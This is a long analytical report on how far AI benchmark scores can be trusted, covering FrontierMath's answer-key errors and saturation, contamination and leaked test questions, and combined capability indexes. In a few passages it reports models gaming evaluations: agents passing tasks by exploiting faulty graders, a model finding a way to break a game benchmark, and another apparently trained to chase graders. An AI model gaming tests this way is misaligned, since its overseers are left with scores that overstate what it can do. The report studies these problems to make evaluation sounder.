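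When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it. The original 300 problems came in three tiers, from very hard undergraduate problems to exploratory problems a doctoral student might meet. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might remain beyond AI for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

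Models may reason at length and run Python code, and they submit the answer as a short program. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a lucky guess is very unlikely and a computer can mark the answers. The format's weakness is that a model can sometimes find the right number without a proper argument.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) examined how far the models of the day could get on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Burnham ran GPT-5 on them 32 times. A single run solved 29%, and the share solved at least once rose with each doubling of the number of runs, but by less each time:

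| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | — |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Burnham concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50% on FrontierMath, even with repeated runs. Across every run of every model that Epoch AI had on file, 165 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. Burnham estimated that rerunning those models would never raise that share past 70%. Epoch AI had estimated at the benchmark's release that 7% of the problems were faulty, and Burnham allowed for 10% to be safe. That left about 20% of FrontierMath as sound problems that the models of the time could not solve.

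Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, was supposed to last much longer. It started with 50 problems, mostly from professors and postdoctoral researchers. 量子位 reports that each contributor spent weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer. At launch, models had solved only three of the problems, using assumptions that happened to be correct but that they hadn't properly justified. The best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI's website suggested that some of the problems might go unsolved for decades.

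### Errors in 42% of the problems

In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grading program for one had rejected correct answers from five model configurations. The other was worded incorrectly, and two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch AI fixed the text. Because the tier is so small, each correction could change a model's score by about two percentage points. Epoch AI also found an error in one of the public problems, where several models had correctly answered the question as written.

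OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and could see much of it, found more errors than expected, according to 量子位. Epoch AI began an audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. On 11 May, Epoch AI wrote on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the AI review had flagged about a third of the problems for fatal errors. By 12 June, when the corrected version came out, the figure had risen to 42%.

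According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed 5 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the original 50 in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the 350 problems were faulty, and 338 problems remain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while models kept a similar ranking.

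In the October analysis, models had failed to solve 43% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3, and the audit has since found faults in 43% of all the problems in those tiers. The unsolved problems and the faulty ones can't have been identical groups, because models solved fewer problems in the harder tiers, which suggests that some of the failures were due to real difficulty. But the 10% allowance for errors was far too small, and many of the problems that seemed too hard for the models probably had faulty questions or answer keys.

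### Tier 4 after the correction

The table gives Tier 4 scores before and after the correction. The sources, all from Epoch AI, are the *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter for the 13%, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for the 31% and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* for the 38%.

| Version | Model | Score on Tier 4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | 量子位 |
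| Original | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Original | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Epoch AI |
| Original | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI |
| Corrected | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Epoch AI |
| Corrected | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 量子位 |
| Corrected | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | OpenAI, via 量子位 |

Plotted on one line, these scores jump 50 points between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. By a rough calculation, the correction could account for up to 23 of those points, and better models would account for the rest. About 62% of the original Tier 4 problems were sound. If GPT-5.4 Pro got no credit for any of the others, its overall score of 38% means that it solved about 61% of the sound ones, and it might have scored about 61% on a fully repaired test.

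On Tiers 1–3, the same calculation raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 50% to 87%, matching Fable 5's score on the corrected set. This would mean that the newer model was no better, which is hard to believe given its lead on Tier 4. The assumption that models got no credit for faulty problems is probably too strong, since they must have got credit for some, for instance where they made the same mistake as the problem's author. Even so, scores from before and after June 2026 should not be plotted on the same chart.

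In September, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Astra's score of 97.6%, which OpenAI rounded to 98% in its launch announcement, is consistent with 40 correct answers out of the 41 private problems. Another model, or another run, had solved the one it missed.

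Epoch AI's criterion was thus that every problem had been solved at least once, which differs from the statistical definition. Astra's lead of about 15 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is 2.3 standard errors by the simple formula, so the tier's scores probably still distinguish those two models, though the formula is unreliable with so few questions. The scores do not distinguish Astra from Fable 5. 量子位 gives Fable 5 90.2% and Epoch AI gave it 88%, a difference of one problem.

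Epoch AI's criterion, unlike the index, can establish that a benchmark's effective ceiling is close to 100%. If some model has matched every answer in the key, and the answers are too complicated to guess, then none of the tasks is impossible. Models eventually solved the Tier 4 problems. If Epoch AI had not repaired Tier 4, scores might well have stalled somewhere above 60%, and people would have argued about why the remaining mathematics was so hard for AI.

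### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, had a similar problem. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, estimated in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers then arranged their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disputed about 18% of the answers. They announced a rolling version that they could keep correcting.

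Experts wrote these questions, yet the error rates are high, partly because of how the makers selected them. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a question with a wrong answer key almost always passes that filter. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but are marked wrong on all those with a wrong key. After the makers discard every question the models got right, 21% of the remaining questions have a wrong key.

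The same thing happens to the failures on any benchmark as models improve. If a share b of the tasks is broken and a model solves a share q of the sound ones, the broken share of its failures is

b/(b + (1 − b)(1 − q))

If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are too broken to pass, they account for 14% of the failures of a model that solves 30% of the sound tasks. Their share rises to 53% for a model that solves 90% of the sound tasks, and to 79% for one that solves 97%. This is why OpenAI found faults in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 struggled with, although a smaller share of the whole benchmark was faulty. It also means that benchmark makers have little reason to look for errors while scores are low, because a few more failures among hundreds attract no attention.

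### Who checks the benchmarks?

Language models have made answer keys much easier to check. In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested 12 models from three companies on 5,406 MMLU questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 of the 69 disputed questions had a wrong key, and that the answer the models shared was correct in 61 cases. When strong models from rival companies agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is usually wrong, at least on questions this easy.

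The method is less reliable at the frontier, where models may make the same mistake. In Land and Bikel's audit of GPQA Diamond, the strong models may have chosen the same plausible wrong options. An automatic search can also miss errors. Epoch AI's final count for FrontierMath was higher than the third of problems that its AI reviewers had flagged, though it may include some less serious faults.

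Errors in a benchmark are harder to find when its questions are secret. Outsiders could not inspect most of FrontierMath, and 19 months passed between its launch and the corrected version. The company that noticed how many errors the original contained was one of the few with access to it.

In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative meant to provide consistent information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on another batch of eight benchmarks. One was graded "Verified", three were "Flawed", and four didn't provide enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to support a general error rate, and Epoch AI may have picked ones it had doubts about. But half of them could not be judged, which is discouraging for anyone who has to rely on the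 published scores. Epoch AI also makes its own benchmarks, which someone else should ideally review.

### Telling a broken test from a limited model

If broken tasks give no credit to anyone, a model's score is

score = (1 − b) × q

As q, the share of sound tasks a model solves, approaches 100%, the score approaches 1 − b, where b is the share of tasks that are broken. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the highest possible score is 70%. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 63%, and a model that solves 97% scores 68%. Both have nearly exhausted the test, although they appear to have plenty left to learn.

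The formula also explains why correcting FrontierMath changed the scores so much but the ranking so little. Broken tasks multiply every score by the same factor, which preserves the ranking but shrinks the gaps between models and lowers the maximum possible score. With 42% of tasks broken, a true difference of ten points appears as about six. A faulty benchmark can therefore rank models adequately and still be badly misleading about how far the best ones have come.

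Running a model more often does little to show whether it has reached a limit. Burnham ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten FrontierMath problems that no model had solved, and it never succeeded. This result could mean that a problem is broken, or that it is sound but GPT-5 solves it very rarely. In Burnham's example, a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, so it solves the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. It would need 709 attempts for an even chance of one success.

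Changing the model or its tools gives better evidence. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in Burnham's pool with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model had. Those problems were therefore possible, and the other models had probably lacked some obscure knowledge. Each failure with a new model, tool or budget makes it more likely that a task is flawed, but the task could still just be hard.

Someone has to check the failed tasks for faults. The most convincing test is then to fix those faults and rerun the same models. If an old model's score jumps, as GPT-5.2 Pro's did on the two Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI fixed in January, the limit was in the benchmark rather than in the model or the harness, which would be the limit if the score barely moved. The fixes must not give away the solution, which was a concern with the more explicit instructions in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

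### What could replace the classic reasoning test

Burnham's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) argues that the familiar recipe behind GPQA and the first FrontierMath tiers is now obsolete. Benchmarks of this kind use text tasks that a human expert can do within hours, that a computer can grade easily, and on which experts outperform the models. The article argues that new benchmarks should give up at least one of these features, and Burnham expects each option to take more time and money than the old recipe did.

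Giving up text takes the least work. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models to find the step in the manual that first uses each part. The top models got about 40% right. One person could make such a test in a week, but models may soon saturate it. Stewart reports that by October, models had become much better at a related task, spotting mistakes in furniture assembly.

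Benchmarks with longer tasks can also saturate quickly. Burnham suggested card games, in which a model would have to improve over many rounds, and large programming projects such as a C compiler. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Games can also have loopholes. Stewart notes that GPT-6 Astra found "a creative way to break" Epoch AI's board game benchmark.

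If a benchmark's tasks aren't easy to grade, people have to judge the work. Burnham proposes using existing systems of judgement. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. A model could similarly submit a paper to a conference or an article to a law review. This would test something closer to real work, but experts' time is expensive, and a committee that meets once a year can't score every new model within a week of its release.

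The last option is to set tasks that no human has managed. Some are optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run as fast as possible, where a model can keep improving after it passes the best human result. Others are unsolved problems in mathematics, which have no answer key that could be wrong and no solutions that could have leaked. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page dates its first benchmark of this kind to January 2026.

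Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a second benchmark in September. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some central to whole fields and others easy once somebody tried them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 unsolved ones he considered important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with $300 of computing and 72 hours per problem.

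GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, disproving one statement for $218 and proving another for $247. Two Claude models (Fable 5 and 5.1) and two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none. Solving two important open problems for under $500 is remarkable, but the benchmark is still a very coarse measure. The difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance, and the other four models are tied at zero although they differ in ability. Akhtar and colleagues' index for these five scores is 0.78, or "high" saturation, even though the best model scored only 3%.

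A bigger budget helped only a little. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra outside the rules of the benchmark, which raised the number of problems Astra had solved at least once from two to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra disproved one of the statements in all six attempts, but it proved each of two others in only one of three attempts.

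Lean guards against false proofs, but a proof can be much longer in Lean than in ordinary mathematical writing. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model could therefore have the right mathematical idea and still reach its spending limit before producing a proof that Lean accepts.

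Errors are still possible in the problem statements. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the 68 into Lean, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. Those passed an initial review, and Epoch AI is looking for more experts to check them. A mistranslated statement might be trivial or impossible to prove, and a model could get credit for settling a different problem from the one Erdős posed.

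## How far does exposure to test questions in training inflate scores?

Most benchmarks, unlike the unsolved Erdős problems, have written answers, often on the web pages from which developers collect training data. Models are therefore commonly exposed in training to a benchmark's questions, answers or close copies of them. This exposure is called contamination, and its effect on scores is hard to measure. Estimates for leading commercial models are scarce and put the increase at a few points or less. The increase may be much larger for some freely downloadable models. The largest well-measured effect, up to about 20 points, comes from agents that look up answers during the test.

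### Four kinds of exposure

| Exposure | Example | What a high score still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copies in the training data | Test questions with their answer key | Little beyond memory of those questions |
| Paraphrases and related documents | A reworded puzzle, or release notes that describe a software fix | Some real knowledge, perhaps only of that kind of question |
| Deliberate training on similar tasks | Thousands of artificial ARC-like puzzles | Real skill at that type of task, which may not extend further |
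| Answers found on the web during the test | The accepted fix on GitHub | Skill at searching, which helps only if someone has already solved the problem |

Training on related documents, such as a project's release notes, doesn't make a score meaningless, because a programmer who has read them is more useful than one who hasn't. Training on similar tasks also benefits any user whose work resembles the test, but the resulting score misleads people who take it as a sign of broader ability.

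### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training text for the test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) did this by indexing very large text collections. In DCLM-baseline, a public collection of web text up to 2022, it found 27.7% of the entries in MMLU and 16.2% of those in MMLU-Pro, a harder version. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, so the matching entries must be older material that its makers reused.

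Outsiders can rarely search the training data that matters most, because the leading companies keep it private. A match alone also doesn't establish contamination, and *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) requires a person to check the original source before counting one.

Canary strings are meant to keep tests out of training data. A benchmark's makers put a unique string of characters in its files, and developers discard any document that contains it. An outsider can also ask a model to complete the string, which it should be unable to do unless it was trained on the files. But the filter misses questions copied to a forum without the string.

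Text searches also miss paraphrased test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such paraphrases in the published training data of Olmo 3. They searched 1% of the general training text and all of the data from later training stages, and had language models judge the closest matches. They found equivalents for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best published filter they tried removed only 6.5% of these equivalents.

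The 100% figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. One exercise is to flatten a nested list, which many Python programmers have done, and a model that learned to do this from ordinary code has learned something useful.

Developers can also miss exact copies of test questions. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, was in Olmo 3's training data even though the Olmo team had filtered that data. The team has since fixed the error. Companies that keep their training data private may have made similar mistakes that outsiders can't find.

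### Making models recite the test

Recall probes work without access to the training data. The tester gives the model part of a test item, or just its name, and checks whether the model can supply the rest.

OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, original fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw task details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

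All three models reproduced some fixes or task texts. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash returned a fix to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. Given only a fragment of a task description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that a Django fix had added.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests depend on a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

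The probe proves that all three models had seen parts of the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recite, and a model may recite a fix that it could have written anyway. As a rough estimate, GPT-5.2 gained 6.2 points if it solved all of the 31 tasks from memory. But some of its answers may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped with other tasks.

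Anthropic tried to estimate how much memorisation inflates SWE-bench scores in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude-based auditor compared each model's patches with the original fixes and estimated the probability that the model had memorised each fix. Anthropic told the auditor to discount similarities that any competent solution would share. It then removed every task for which this probability was above 0.7 for any of the compared models, which was 8–15% of each SWE-bench version it checked. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead had been 13.1 points, so most of it remained.

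This is decent evidence that memorization didn't produce most of the lead. It is weaker evidence about how inflated either model's score was, because the inflation they share cancels out when the scores are compared. The auditor could also miss a model that has memorized what the hidden tests require but writes its own code to satisfy them.

### A model that had read the test

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had the training that turns them into assistants. Each model got a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in order and with the original misspelling "examble".

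Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer when none of these were in its prompt. ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of GSM8K (a test of grade-school arithmetic) and 34.6% of the 448-question version of GPQA. The other three models leaked no GPQA questions. The table shows each model's average over 20 benchmarks, before and after Qin and colleagues marked its leaked questions wrong.

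| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when every leaked question is counted as wrong. But this adjustment is far too harsh, because it assumes that ERNIE would have failed all of those questions if it hadn't seen them. It lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, and a model like this can surely solve more than 17% of grade-school math problems.

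The same figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked GSM8K questions right and 86% of the others. If it had done only as well on the leaked questions as on the rest, its score would have been about 5 points lower rather than 74. This probably underestimates the inflation, because ERNIE may also have seen questions that it didn't recite. The size of the inflation is very uncertain even when there is direct proof that a model had read most of a test.

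A controlled experiment can narrow the range by training the same model with and without the test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. One version trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks and averaged 53.3%. It still got only 40% of the questions right on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition included in its training data. Training on 1.2 million clean examples, with no test questions, raised the average to 61.2%, a larger gain than training on the test produced.

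Recall probes can also mislead. All four base models appeared to leak 13–14% of WinoGrande, because its sentences come in nearly identical pairs and a model given one can often produce the other. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, yet ERNIE leaked only 6.1% of it, presumably because the reference solutions differ. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls such detection methods "noisy and contested".

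Qin and colleagues also argue that the problem is getting worse, but only one of their comparisons follows a model family over time. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden test requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. A stronger model might guess more of the requirements. However, an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, which Qin and colleagues replicated in part, found that K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after the task file had changed to contradict it, which guessing doesn't explain well.

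### Questions a model cannot have seen

Testers can come closer to measuring inflation by comparing scores on old questions with scores on fresh ones. For example, *AntiLeakBench* (2024) tested 12 models on questions about facts from before a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, and about facts that changed after it. The prompt included the relevant text, so the models didn't need to know the newer facts already. A drop in accuracy after the cutoff suggests that exposure helped with the older questions, provided that the newer ones aren't harder.

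New competitions serve a similar purpose for stronger models. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after Claude Mythos Preview's training cutoff, so leaked solutions cannot explain the model's score. Anthropic measured 97.6% for Mythos Preview and 42.3% for Opus 4.6. However, the olympiad has only six problems, and two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models.

Another way to measure inflation is to compare models' scores on old questions with their scores on new ones of similar difficulty. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new questions designed to match GSM8K. Some model families scored clearly lower on GSM1k, but the strongest models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

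Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in research papers. To test whether this inflated scores, it altered 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered versions than on the originals. Widespread exposure therefore seems to have added little to scores, although a test of 100 items could easily miss a few points of inflation, and the altered questions may have been slightly easier.

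Developers can't always write enough comparable variants of a benchmark's questions. Anthropic also found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on exam and textbook material, in its training data. It couldn't write enough variants for that test, so it left the benchmark out of the system card.

Other twin tests have found large drops. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, the benchmark that Artificial Analysis adopted in place of SWE-bench Pro. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain all of either drop.

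A gap between scores on two unrelated tests is much weaker evidence of contamination. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE, and suggests contamination as a possible reason. But DeepSWE is also harder, and a weak model could score zero for that reason alone.

### Answers found during the test

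An agent with web access can find an answer it never saw in training. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked agents' searches on six medical benchmarks for links to benchmark or exam sites, pages containing the question, and pages that also gave the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research found pages giving the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions.

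Wang and colleagues report that suspicious links in an agent's search results inflate its scores by up to 4%. The figure matches their results on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the questions for which its searches returned no suspicious links. The 4% is a weak estimate, because those questions may have been harder for other reasons and because on another benchmark, MedQA, the agent did better without such links.

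Running the same tasks with and without access to the answers is a better method. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes such a comparison by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Cursor restricted internet access and removed the project history where agents could find the original fixes.

| Model | Benchmark | Usual access | Restricted access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
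| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 15 points to 6, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models depended on access that the restrictions removed. Some of that access may have been legitimate, such as reading documentation. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but the result is more believable because Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on Pro.

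Agents also sometimes pass a task by exploiting a faulty grader, which raises the score without any exposure to the answer.

Testing a model without search tools can also show what it has memorised. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure information online. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% with tools and its usual reasoning mode both turned off. In some of the answers without tools, it still worked through the clues at length using knowledge from training. Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among the shorter answers a better upper limit on memorisation.

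### Who could see FrontierMath?

Benchmark makers often guard against contamination with a held-out set, but this protects a test only from people who cannot see that set. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and its o3 model then set a record on it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the original 300 problems and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout.

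Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. It announced the partnership around the time of o3's launch, but didn't explain OpenAI's access until later. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about the arrangement. In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and one commenter urged Epoch AI to get it in writing.

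Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

The holdout was to have 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. This rules out training on Epoch AI's solutions, but OpenAI could still write its own solutions or train on similar problems. With so few problems, the comparison is also imprecise. If a model solves about half of the problems, the 95% interval around the difference between its scores on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250 is roughly ±15 points. The holdout could therefore reveal a large boost from memorisation but would probably miss one of five or ten points.

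OpenAI's access to FrontierMath complicates comparisons with other companies, because OpenAI could study what kind of mathematics the test requires. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath.

### Why a private test can still be trained for

Keeping questions secret doesn't hide what kind of questions they are. Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much this matters using MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. They split 250 questions in half and paraphrased only one half. They mixed the paraphrases into ordinary training data, with four paraphrases of each question per 10,000 examples, a rate they had estimated from Olmo 3's data.

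Three small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the paraphrases. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the version trained without paraphrases got worse during training. The effect could be quite different in a frontier model, since these models were small and went through the data ten times. But the experiment shows that training on paraphrases of some benchmark questions can raise a model's score on others it has never seen.

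Such gains can reflect a broader skill. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on paraphrases of MBPP exercises, its score on HumanEval also rose, from 55% to 67%. They found no similar benefit on a related test after training Olmo 3 on MuSR, but the model scored near chance on that test, so a benefit was unlikely to show. They recommend reporting each benchmark alongside a related one on which the model scores well above chance. If only the score on the trained benchmark rises, the model has probably learned the test format more than the underlying skill.

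LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a possible case of inflated scores. Kimi K3 scored close to GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos on public coding benchmarks, but on most of LatchBio's biology tests it performed more like the older Opus 4.6. It also kept referring to a "grader", even when there was none. The model may be better at coding than at biology, but the references to a grader suggest that its training focused heavily on tests.

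Published scores can also help developers optimise for a private test set, as happened in the repeated competitions on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize therefore tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also requires commercial providers on its main leaderboard to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that paying customers push developers towards general ability. This safeguard is weak because a company can serve its customers well and still train for the test.

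Replacing a benchmark's questions after models' training cutoffs means the models can't have memorised the new answers, and *Autonomous Research Agents* describes this as the only durable fix. It also makes scores from different years harder to compare, because both the questions and the models have changed. Developers can still train on the old versions, so new questions in the same style are only partly new to their models.

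In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Anthropic's filtered SWE-bench results are close to this, but outsiders still have to trust the company's search of its own training data.

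## Do combined indexes and task-length measures follow the frontier better?

Any single benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty and eventually saturates, so researchers have looked for measures that last longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's time horizon measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

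The index and the time horizon follow several years of progress better than one benchmark can, but both have become less precise for the best models. Perplexity doesn't depend on a supply of hard questions, but it misses much of what models learn late in training.

### How the index links different tests

The index builds on the S-shaped curve from the first section, in which a model's expected score depends on its ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover fewer than one in five of the possible model-benchmark combinations, so many pairs of models shared few or no benchmarks. The method can still compare them through other models tested on both sets of benchmarks.

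Suppose three models took two tests, and only model Y took both:

| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | — |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | — | 73% |

If both curves have a slope of 1, a score s implies that

ability − difficulty = ln(s/(1 − s))

If test A's difficulty is set to 0, X's score of 50% on it puts X's ability at 0, and Y's 88% puts Y's at 2. Y's 27% on test B means that Y is 1 unit below B's difficulty, so B's difficulty is 3. Z's 73% on B puts Z 1 unit above it, at 4. The fit then predicts that Z would score 98% on test A, which Z did not take, and that X would score 5% on test B, which X did not take.

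The real calculation also estimates a slope for each benchmark. It finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Top scores and yearly growth

On 23 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch AI's index with 169, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 168. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both had 166. In late November, Parekh (2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI a "model score" of 174 each in *AI*, probably from the same index.

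Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites a newer Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year. The rise from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 to 169 in October 2026 is about 16 points a year.

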